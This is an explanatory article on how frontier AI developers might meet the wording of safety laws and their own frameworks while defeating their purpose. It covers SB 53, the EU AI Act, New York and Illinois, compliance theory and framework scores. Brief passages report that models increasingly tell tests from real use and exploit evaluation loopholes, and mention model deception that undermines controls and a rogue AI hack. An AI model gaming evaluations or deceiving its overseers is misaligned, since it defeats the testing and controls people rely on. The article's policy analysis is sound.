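# Letter-of-the-law compliance with AI safety rules by developers

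## What letter-of-the-law compliance is and which AI rules it concerns

Letter-of-the-law compliance, or literal compliance for short, means meeting the wording of an obligation in a way that defeats its purpose. In tax law, for example, an adviser may build a transaction that fits the text of an exemption but does nothing the legislature wanted to encourage. The same problem can arise with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they now have written safety obligations. Some are voluntary policies that the developers wrote themselves, and others are laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for such models in August 2026.

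### Three conditions

A company's conduct counts as literal compliance when it arguably satisfies the text of a written obligation but defeats one of the obligation's purposes. The obligation can be in a statute, a code or a policy that the company has published.

For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish, among other things, a "mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". A company could publish an e-mail address and never open the inbox. The address is arguably the kind of mechanism the written rule requires, but nobody outside the company could reach it that way.

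Small changes to the facts produce different cases. A company that publishes no address is in plain breach. One that gives a junior employee an hour a week to answer the mail does about as little as the text allows, but people still get through, so this is minimal compliance that preserves the rule's purpose. If a company instead publishes a chatbot that forwards messages to its staff, it could have an honest dispute with the regulator over whether someone typing to the chatbot is communicating "with the frontier developer", because the text is unclear.

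In practice, these categories can be hard to tell apart. A company that has always read a clause a certain way will give the same explanation as one that adopted the reading the week it needed it. It helps to check whether the company stated its reading before it had something to gain, and whether it has ever kept to that reading against its own interests. Whether conduct is a plain breach also depends on who interprets the rule. SB 53 is to be construed liberally to give effect to its purposes, and a judge who took this instruction seriously might well hold that the unread inbox violates the statute. The definition therefore requires only that conduct *arguably* satisfies the text.

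The definition also leaves out motive. A company may defeat a rule's purpose deliberately, through neglect, or because the drafters left a gap that nobody noticed. Outsiders can seldom tell why a company acted as it did, although they can usually compare its conduct with the rule's text.

### Where a purpose comes from

A rule's purpose is harder to establish than its wording, but legislatures often state it. EU regulations open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the articles that follow, and American statutes may open with legislative findings. In SB 53's sixteen findings, the California Legislature declares that some developers' reporting is not enough to protect the public, that the government needs to learn of serious incidents promptly, and that the Legislature intends "to create more transparency".

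The findings draw in turn on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. The report's motto was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that in practice the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. According to the guide, the law is also meant to build up evidence about AI risks for later policy. A vague disclosure would defeat that aim even if the company were perfectly safe.

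When a policy is voluntary, the company's own statement of the policy's purpose serves the same function as the findings in a statute. This evidence is convenient because a company can hardly complain about being held to its own stated aim, but the company can also rewrite the statement.

Even a well-documented purpose can be disputed, because most laws have more than one. In a single finding of SB 53, the California Legislature states its intent to create transparency and adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, in proportion to the risks they can foresee. The act can therefore be read as a law about disclosure or a law about care. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* finds in it "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*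 (2026) treats it as regulation centred on disclosure, and examines whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, presented it as a transparency measure in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The operative clauses fit the disclosure reading better, since none of them sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The care reading has some support because each large developer must follow its own published policy, but this lets the developer decide how demanding its duty of care is.

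Whether a developer has complied only with the letter of a law can depend on what purpose the law is taken to have. A developer might publish a clear, honest policy with weak safeguards and follow it faithfully. This serves the law's purpose if that purpose is transparency, because anyone can see how weak the safeguards are. But if the law is meant to ensure due care, the developer has followed its wording and defeated its purpose.

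Bargaining can also make a law's purpose harder to identify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, so a critic who measures companies against the sponsor's original hopes may be using a purpose that the legislature never enacted. In Europe, the stated aims are so broad that a company that did very little could find something in them to support it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the rules aim to foster "trustworthy AI in Europe", and the wider package around the Act protects safety and fundamental rights while also strengthening investment and innovation.

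### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Most of the obligations concern a few kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

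Frameworks are usually built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger specified safeguards. A threshold might be the point where a model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. The developer tests the model before release. If the results show that the model has reached the threshold, the developer has to add the safeguards, such as filters on questions about weapons or tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). Some developers also add safeguards when the tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this for models released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

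The developer then describes its tests and safeguards in a system card, also called a model card, which it publishes with the model. Readers learn what the company tested and what it concluded. The company also chose the test and the threshold, and the reported results don't show whether those choices were sensible.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 turned this voluntary practice into a legal duty. The statute covers frontier models, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

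A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including its capability thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using its models inside the company. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

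The statute fixes the topics a developer must address, but the word "approaches" leaves the content to the company. Read literally, the law could let a developer address outside assessment by writing that it decides case by case whether to have any. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the required level of detail among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the state laws, makes a serious case for this design, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But because breaking one's own framework is a violation, a company that writes strict and specific commitments exposes itself to more liability than one that writes loose ones.

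Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which now contains these duties, a system card with this information is enough. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if it describes and justifies what it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

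The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban gives a cautious legal department some reason to say less in public. The duty to publish counters this, but only for the documents that the statute requires, not for interviews or blog posts.

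Developers must also report each "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The definition is narrow, and most of it requires that someone has already come to harm:

- death or bodily injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from loss of control over a model;
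- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where the statute's idea of catastrophe is a single incident with more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that undermines the developer's controls and materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies to large frontier developers and is at most $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest of these developers, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

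### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has stronger wording. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and give the model adequate cybersecurity. A company cannot meet a duty to mitigate a risk merely by describing its approach, but words such as "mitigate" and "adequate" leave companies unsure how much they must do.

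The Code of Practice is meant to settle some of that uncertainty. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with industry and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to write a framework, to define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. So in Europe, too, companies write part of the standard for their own conduct, but there a regulator receives their reasoning and can dispute it.

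These duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is a separate offence. The power to demand information may matter more for literal compliance than the size of the fines, because the regulator no longer has to rely on what the company chose to publish.

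### New York and Illinois

Two more states have copied SB 53's structure and most of its definitions. In early December 2026 neither law is yet in effect.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. The law firm A&O Shearman noted at the time that lawmakers had reportedly agreed to amend it in the new year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

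The New York Legislature's amending bill requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

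Illinois has gone further on verification. Its act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Whistleblower protections and the duty to give the state a disclosure statement take effect on 1 January 2027. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the engrossed bill, a version from before the governor's signature, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). One of those duties is to follow its own framework, so the auditor will partly be checking the company against a text the company wrote. Incident deadlines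 and maximum fines match New York's.

### Five ways of complying literally

A company has roughly five ways to meet the wording of such obligations while defeating their purpose. A single case can involve several of them.

One way to comply with only the letter of a rule is to stay outside its definitions. Every duty above applies only to a defined thing, such as a frontier model or a critical safety incident. SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's AI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is evidence of a gap in the law's wording, but not by itself evidence that OpenAI deliberately stayed outside the definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers.

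A company can also write its own lenient rule, most easily where the law tells it to write one. SB 53 requires a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. A developer might specify once a year and defend that as reasonable. New York's version of the clause requires the state office to agree to the schedule.

Reinterpreting the text after the fact is the hardest of the five to prove because it looks like honest disagreement. One example is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Critics allege that the company's framework called for safeguards that the release lacked, and OpenAI maintains that the framework did not call for them.

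Another kind of letter-of-the-law compliance is to provide what a rule requires in a form that doesn't serve the rule's purpose, such as an inbox that nobody reads. A familiar example is a cookie banner that takes one click to accept and five to refuse.

When a rule requires testing, a model can perform well on the test and behave differently elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. This can happen without the company intending it. The company can run every test its framework requires, report the scores truthfully in the system card, and release a model whose behaviour in use nobody has measured.

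## Theories of why firms can obey a rule and defeat its purpose

Most theories of how firms obey a rule while defeating its purpose come from tax, accounting and employment law, where firms did this long before anyone regulated AI. Some scholars blame precise rules, because a firm that knows exactly what a rule covers can design around it, while others blame vague rules, because they let firms decide what counts as compliance. Two more theories concern how compliance is checked: auditors drift towards examining paperwork, and people put their effort into whatever is measured.

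### Designing around a precise rule

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, uses the term creative compliance for cases where a firm arranges its conduct to fit a rule's wording while still doing, in substance, what the drafters wanted to stop. With tax, for example, some people pay willingly, some pay and complain, and some break the law, for instance by taking cash abroad without declaring it. People with enough money or know-how can also comply creatively, by having lawyers rearrange their affairs until the bill no longer applies.

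She argues, drawing on joint work with Christopher Whelan, that legislators have to put a rule into fixed words, with definitions, thresholds and exemptions, and that a firm's advisers search those words for a loophole. The advisers then change the legal form of a transaction to fit the loophole without changing its economics. The firm can now claim to have complied, and often nobody contests the claim. Even a firm that loses in court has only been wrong about the law, so it usually escapes the penalties and stigma of fraud. If the legislature responds with another precise rule, the advisers search the new wording for another loophole.

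British employers went through this cycle with national insurance contributions, a charge on pay. Financial firms began to pay large bonuses in shares, on which they owed no contributions. The government extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". The firms then switched to fine wine, which was not traded on a recognised exchange but which employees could sell for cash straight away.

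A more elaborate device, the orphan subsidiary, kept debts out of group accounts in the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' losses and liabilities in those accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. So B would issue equal amounts of two classes of share, one to A and one to A's bank, which left A with exactly half. A and the bank also appointed half the directors each, so A did not control the board's composition. But A's directors had two votes for every one held by the bank's directors, so A won every decision. A could have B borrow heavily for a risky acquisition, and none of the debt would appear in A's accounts. According to McBarnet, household-name companies routinely used devices like this.

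In her view, precise wording isn't enough. Someone also has to treat the law as raw material to work on, and pay for the work. She therefore doubts that broader law will solve the problem, and Britain's experience gives her some support. In 1989 Parliament replaced the old definition of a subsidiary with a wide one that depended on whether the parent actually exercised control. Firms responded with the deadlocked joint venture, in which two companies each held half of a third, said that neither of them controlled it, and both left it out of their accounts.

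The same thing happened to a principle that judges had made. In the *Ramsay* case, the courts judged a circular tax scheme by its substance, remarking that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Promoters of later schemes wrote a business purpose into the minutes and stretched out the timetable. Firms also asked for guidance on how a principle would apply to them, then treated the guidance as a new set of rules.

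Regulators were slow to use their broad powers. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which policed company accounts, announced that technical compliance was not enough if accounts failed to give a "true and fair" view. In its first ten years, it never used its powers against such accounts. One accounting regulator told McBarnet and Whelan that "a daft judge can kill a standard," and a defeat in court could have weakened the panel's principle for every later case.

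McBarnet's evidence comes from interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and from well-known compliance devices. It shows in detail how creative compliance works, but not how common it is or whether firms get round principles less often than rules. California's SB 53 contains thresholds of the kind she describes, such as 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue. A developer just below the revenue threshold has good reason to care about how the statute counts affiliates.

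### Filling in a vague rule

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but included little detail on how to comply. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, spent much of her career studying how employers responded. Her theory of legal endogeneity is that the content of a vague law comes from inside the organisations it regulates.

Employers who are unsure what anti-discrimination law requires turn to personnel managers and lawyers, who recommend visible structures: an anti-discrimination policy, an equal-opportunity office and an internal grievance procedure. Employers copy one another until a respectable company is expected to have all three. When an employee sues, the company points to these structures, and the judge, who has seen them at other well-run firms, accepts them as evidence that the company treats people fairly. More employers then adopt them because courts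 approve. By this stage, without a vote in any legislature, firms have largely settled what the law requires.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016), summarises her view that these structures look like safeguards against discrimination but leave employees treated much as before. This symbolic compliance can occur without any intent to deceive, because a personnel manager can sincerely believe in a grievance procedure that rarely helps anybody.

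Edelman's most direct evidence is about judges. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and four colleagues coded a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished opinions that only mentioned a company's structures, opinions that treated them as relevant, and opinions that deferred to them. A judge deferred by inferring fair treatment from a structure's existence without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. In 1998 the Supreme Court moved somewhat in the same direction when it let employers defend certain harassment suits partly by showing that the employee had unreasonably failed to use a complaint procedure.

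The opinions are good evidence about how judges reason but weaker evidence about workplaces, because a judge may defer to a procedure that happens to work well, and most grievances never reach a court.

The law professor Ari Waldman extended the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software. Waldman argues that companies turned open phrases in privacy laws, such as "privacy by design", into forms, checklists and purchased tools, which came to substitute for actually protecting people's data. Such interviews can show what people inside a company think compliance consists of, but they can't measure how much privacy users lost as a result.

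Langevoort (2016) points to incentives to explain why advisers recommend structures that do so little. Consultants and vendors have programmes to sell, in-house compliance staff gain resources and status as the programmes grow, and nobody really knows whether the programmes work. *Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation, identifies three conditions for symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for firms.

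AI safety law meets all three conditions to some degree. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they "approach" each risk, no one has an agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and developers rely on policy staff, lawyers and outside assessors to say what good practice is. That makes symbolic compliance likely enough to watch for. But it's still unclear when symbolic structures might be effective. For example, a company may set up an incident office for show and then hire someone who takes the job seriously.

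### Auditing the records

An outside auditor can ask whether a structure works, but the accounting scholar Michael Power explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why audits often disappoint. Auditors have limited time and usually know less about the business than the people who run it, so it's cheaper to examine the firm's system for controlling its work than to examine the work itself. The firm learns what auditors look for and builds a system that produces the right records. The auditor confirms that the records exist and agree with one another, and the public takes the signed report as assurance about the work.

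*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) describes how, before 1987, Australian nursing home inspectors concentrated on things they could check with a ruler, a thermometer or a doctor's signature. A signature doesn't show whether the resident received decent care, which is harder to check. An auditor of a frontier developer could likewise confirm that a safety committee met and approved a release without learning whether anyone on the committee had understood the test results.

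Power's argument is an interpretation of how auditing spread through British public life, and he didn't measure how often audits fail. Records are also useful, and the danger is in relying on them alone. Without minutes and test logs, no outsider could reconstruct why a company released a model, and a firm that has to write down its reasons may think harder about them.

### Putting effort where someone measures it

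Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reach a similar result by studying an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

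A stripped-down version of the model shows why the opponents have a point. A worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure, *t₁*, and one that it can't, *t₂*. Pay consists of a fixed wage *β* plus a bonus *α* for each unit of measured output. The personal cost of working, *C*, depends only on total effort. If we ignore risk, the worker chooses the efforts that maximise

*β + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)*

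If the worker moves one unit of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one, total effort stays the same, so the work is no harder, but pay rises by *α*. The worker gains from every such move, however small the bonus, and keeps going until *t₂* is zero. If *α* is zero, the worker has no financial reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the effort as the employer asks.

When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a flat wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task very well. The full model adds a charge for risk, *½rα²σ²*, where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and *σ²* is the variance of the measurement error, so noisy measures are a second reason for weak bonuses. Real jobs are less extreme, because most people get tired of doing one thing and care somewhat about the rest of their work, but the effect is in the same direction.

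A regulator of AI developers is in roughly the employer's position. It can easily see whether a company published its report on time, but it can hardly see whether the company's tests would have caught a dangerous ability. If the same few researchers do both jobs, a heavier penalty for late reports will move some of their hours from testing to writing, even if nobody intends any harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers group tasks by how measurable they are and give each group to a different person. Here, that would mean separating the people who write the reports from the people who look for the dangers.

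The flat-wage result applies less well to AI developers. It assumes that people will do a fair amount of useful work without a reward. That is a reasonable assumption about teachers, but a company racing to release its next model may do very little unmeasured safety work if nobody presses it.

### Whether precision or vagueness is to blame

The theories of symbolic and creative compliance lead to opposite advice about how specific a rule should be. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches the use of outside assessors. Under Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, this clause is too open, and the legislature should have been specific, for example by requiring an independent assessor to test each model for twenty working days before release. Under McBarnet's theory of creative compliance, that specific rule would invite evasion. A company could comply by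 hiring an undemanding assessor, giving it a restricted version of the model, and ending the test on the twentieth day.

*General Characteristics of Rules*, by the economist Louis Kaplow (2012), makes a distinction that removes part of the conflict. It separates how detailed a law is from when somebody settles the detail, whereas in ordinary speech a rule is precise and a standard is vague. Lawmakers can settle the detail in advance, or a court can do so after people have acted. Lawmakers had settled it in advance in McBarnet's best cases, but they left it open in Edelman's, where employers supplied it before any court did.

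The two processes can happen in sequence. A vague statute leads a company to write a precise internal checklist, which staff can satisfy to the letter while missing the point of the statute. AI safety laws require this sequence when they oblige a developer to write its own framework and then follow it. McBarnet describes much the same process, in which guidance and case law narrow principles into rules.

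Cost is one consideration when lawmakers choose how much to settle in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observes that a rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because lawmakers must work out the right conduct beforehand, but costs less each time someone has to interpret it or a court has to apply it. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a good rule costs $2 million more than writing a standard and saves $10,000 in legal work every time the question comes up. The rule is cheaper once the question has come up more than 200 times. Questions of traffic law come up that often in a morning, but a handful of frontier developers release only a few models each a year, and a rule about testing them may be out of date before the savings cover its extra cost. On cost alone, then, the case for standards is fairly strong, but it weakens if companies exploit the standard.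 A developer knows far better than any regulator what a precaution would cost, and can exaggerate that cost when it argues about what was reasonable.

In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the criminologist John Braithwaite argues that a broad principle can be more predictable than detailed rules when conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake. He is answering the usual objection to standards, that nobody can predict what they require. He accepts that rules give more certainty when conduct is simple and stable. But in complex areas, lawmakers have to add a rule for each new way around the existing ones. The rules multiply, overlap and conflict, and a well-advised firm can choose among them. Eventually a lawyer can predict the outcome better from one broad principle than from the accumulated rules. Picciotto's *Constructing Compliance* (2004) takes up Braithwaite's proposal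 for international tax, which is to combine general principles with specific rules.

Nursing home inspections provide some hard evidence on how consistently inspectors apply broad standards. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 very broad standards, including that a home should respect residents' dignity and provide a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected inspectors to disagree widely over them. They sent an experienced nurse into a sample of 50 homes alongside the government's team. The nurse and the team each graded every standard as met, in need of action or in need of urgent action, and didn't discuss their views until they had finished. Agreement between their total scores for a home was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. They gave "homelike environment" the same grade in 88% of homes. The researchers also watched inspections in the United States, where the standards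 came with far more detailed protocols, and concluded that the Australian ratings were much more consistent.

This result is striking but narrower than it may look. Consistent inspectors can all be wrong in the same way. The researchers also suspected that inspectors trained in different Australian states would disagree. And government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, so the inspectors were working with ideas that most people in the field already shared. No such agreement exists yet about what risk from a frontier model is acceptable.

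Governments have acted on similar reasoning. Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, argued for the Australian Treasury that tax law written as principles can be more certain and less complex than detailed black-letter law. But Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, points out that few real systems rely purely on principles or purely on detailed rules. SB 53 uses exact numbers to define who must comply but describes their duties loosely. A developer near the edge of the definitions has reason to comply creatively, while one well inside them is more likely to comply symbolically.

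### The case for relying on the text

A lawyer for a company that complies literally would say that it is obeying the law, not cheating. People can only plan around rules they can read. The British judge Lord Diplock, whom *The Principle of Legality* quotes, held that citizens should be able to "know in advance what are the legal consequences" of what they do, and that where a statute governs, they learn this from the statute's words. If a regulator can punish a company that followed those words for violating their purpose, then the words did not give the company fair notice of its duty.

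In 1981 the authorities successfully prosecuted the directors of a company called Argyll for including another firm in their group accounts before they had fully acquired it. The directors had followed substance over form, because they already effectively controlled the firm and thought that including it would make the accounts truer. The Department of Trade then stressed that companies must follow the legal definitions strictly. McBarnet recounts how promoters of the orphan subsidiary later relied on the case, which let them argue that the law required directors to leave such companies out.

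Tax lawyers argue most forcefully for precise law when they oppose general anti-avoidance rules, which let authorities cancel the benefit of a transaction that complies with the letter of tax law. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?* argues that a legislature should define what the state may take as precisely as it should define crimes, because taxation takes people's property by compulsion. Bruce (2023), in *The Burden of Proof in Taxation Disputes*, objects that in Australian avoidance cases the taxpayer has to disprove the tax commissioner's view, which he thinks violates procedural fairness as well as certainty. His fairly modest remedy is to require the commissioner to produce evidence or to let a court examine the decision.

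The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defends literal reading on other grounds. In *Formalism* (1988), he argues that a rule's language can restrict the people who apply it, and sometimes should. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he adds that scholars often overstate the argument that rules provide certainty, and that rules matter more because they allocate power. The argument about power is the harder objection to answer in AI safety. If California's Attorney General could punish conduct for defeating SB 53's purpose, the Attorney General would in effect choose between the disclosure and care readings of the act, a choice the legislature never made.

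People can also appeal to a rule's purpose to excuse a plain breach. Some people who broke Britain's lockdown rules in 2020, for example, said they had kept to the spirit of the rules.

These arguments are strong against fining a company for conduct the text appeared to allow. They are much weaker against criticizing the company, or against legislation that closes the gap for the future. Even the most specific rule has borderline cases, so some unclarity is unavoidable. A developer that wrote its own framework can hardly complain that it had no notice of the text, though it may still disagree in good faith about what the words mean.

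### When avoidance pays

A company weighing up an avoidance scheme may also do some arithmetic. Let *G* be what it gains by avoiding a duty, *p* the chance that it pays a penalty, and *F* the size of that penalty. The expected penalty is *pF*, so on money alone avoidance pays when

*G > pF*

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would gain $50 million by skipping the substance of a safety duty and releasing a model early, and that the chance of a penalty is 10%. The actual maximum fines are $1 million per violation in California and 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU.

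| | California, one violation | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine (*F*) | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected penalty (*pF*) | $0.1 million | $60 million |
| Does avoidance pay? | Yes | No, by $10 million |
| Chance of a penalty at which the gain disappears | None, even at 100% | About 8.3% |

At the same 10% chance of a penalty for each violation, California would have to count more than 500 violations to make avoidance unprofitable. The European result is fragile too. If the chance of a penalty falls to 5%, the expected penalty is $30 million and avoidance pays again. It also pays if the Commission tends to impose fines well below the maximum. And because the European cap depends on a company's turnover, not its gain, a developer with $1 billion in turnover would risk at most $30 million for the same $50 million gain.

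Literal compliance lowers *p*. To impose a penalty, a regulator has to notice the conduct, decide to bring a case and win it, and a plausible reading of the text makes the last two less likely. Suppose an open breach carries a 50% chance of a penalty and a literal reading cuts this to 10%. The reading is then worth 40% of the fine, or $0.4 million in California and $240 million in the EU. A bigger fine deters companies, but it also makes it worthwhile for them to spend more on lawyers to find such a reading.

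Managers may not calculate like this. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations in the nursing-home industry and compared their answers with official compliance records. Executives who thought inspectors would detect a violation were somewhat more likely to comply, but the researchers found no effect from either the likelihood or the severity of a sanction. The available sanctions covered a narrow range, and a small nursing home has little in common with a frontier developer with its own legal department, so the study doesn't show how such a developer would respond to a $600 million fine. But it gives regulators a reason to spend on detection before they ask for higher maximum penalties.

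## What the text of developers' safety frameworks commits them to

A developer that writes its own safety rules can word them so that they are hard to break. The wording now has legal consequences in California, where large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. Researchers who read the frameworks clause by clause found few firm promises and many passages that leave the decision to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written separate documents for legal compliance, which leave out some of their more ambitious plans.

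### Scores for twelve frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve companies that did so. The researchers worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, broke the same promise by publishing nothing.

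The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from older dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. One is whether the company states how much harm it is willing to accept from each kind of risk, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it covers part of it with little detail, 75% if it covers it well with minor gaps, and 100% if nobody could reasonably ask for more. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". The total is a weighted average in which identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company each count for a quarter.

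Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.)

These numbers are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. Nuclear operators had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. So they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

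| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The 54% is more informative than the median because it compares companies with their competitors rather than with nuclear power stations. But a high score doesn't mean a framework is strict. The researchers checked whether a framework covers a subject, so a company could earn marks for a clearly defined capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Raters who look beyond the frameworks also reach different results. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

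### Wording that leaves the choice to the company

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development. Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise to pause when a model passes a certain test, but a company that says only that it may consider pausing keeps its word even if it never discusses the matter. Companies also tend to promise future safeguards without naming them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

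*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the wording of a single framework more closely. Its method comes from affordance theory, which studies how the design of a thing makes actions easier or harder. In the theory's terms, a speed bump discourages fast driving and a locked gate refuses entry. The paper sorts the framework's statements by whether each one demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. People can get round all of these except demands and refusals.

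They did this for the three parties that make decisions under the framework: the chief executive or a delegate, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, and a safety committee of the board. The advisory group reviews a model's test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive can accept or reject the recommendations, or decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision but doesn't have to. Coggins and colleagues classed all the framework's provisions on testing for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks as requests, and found no demands. They concluded that the framework doesn't guarantee any mitigation.

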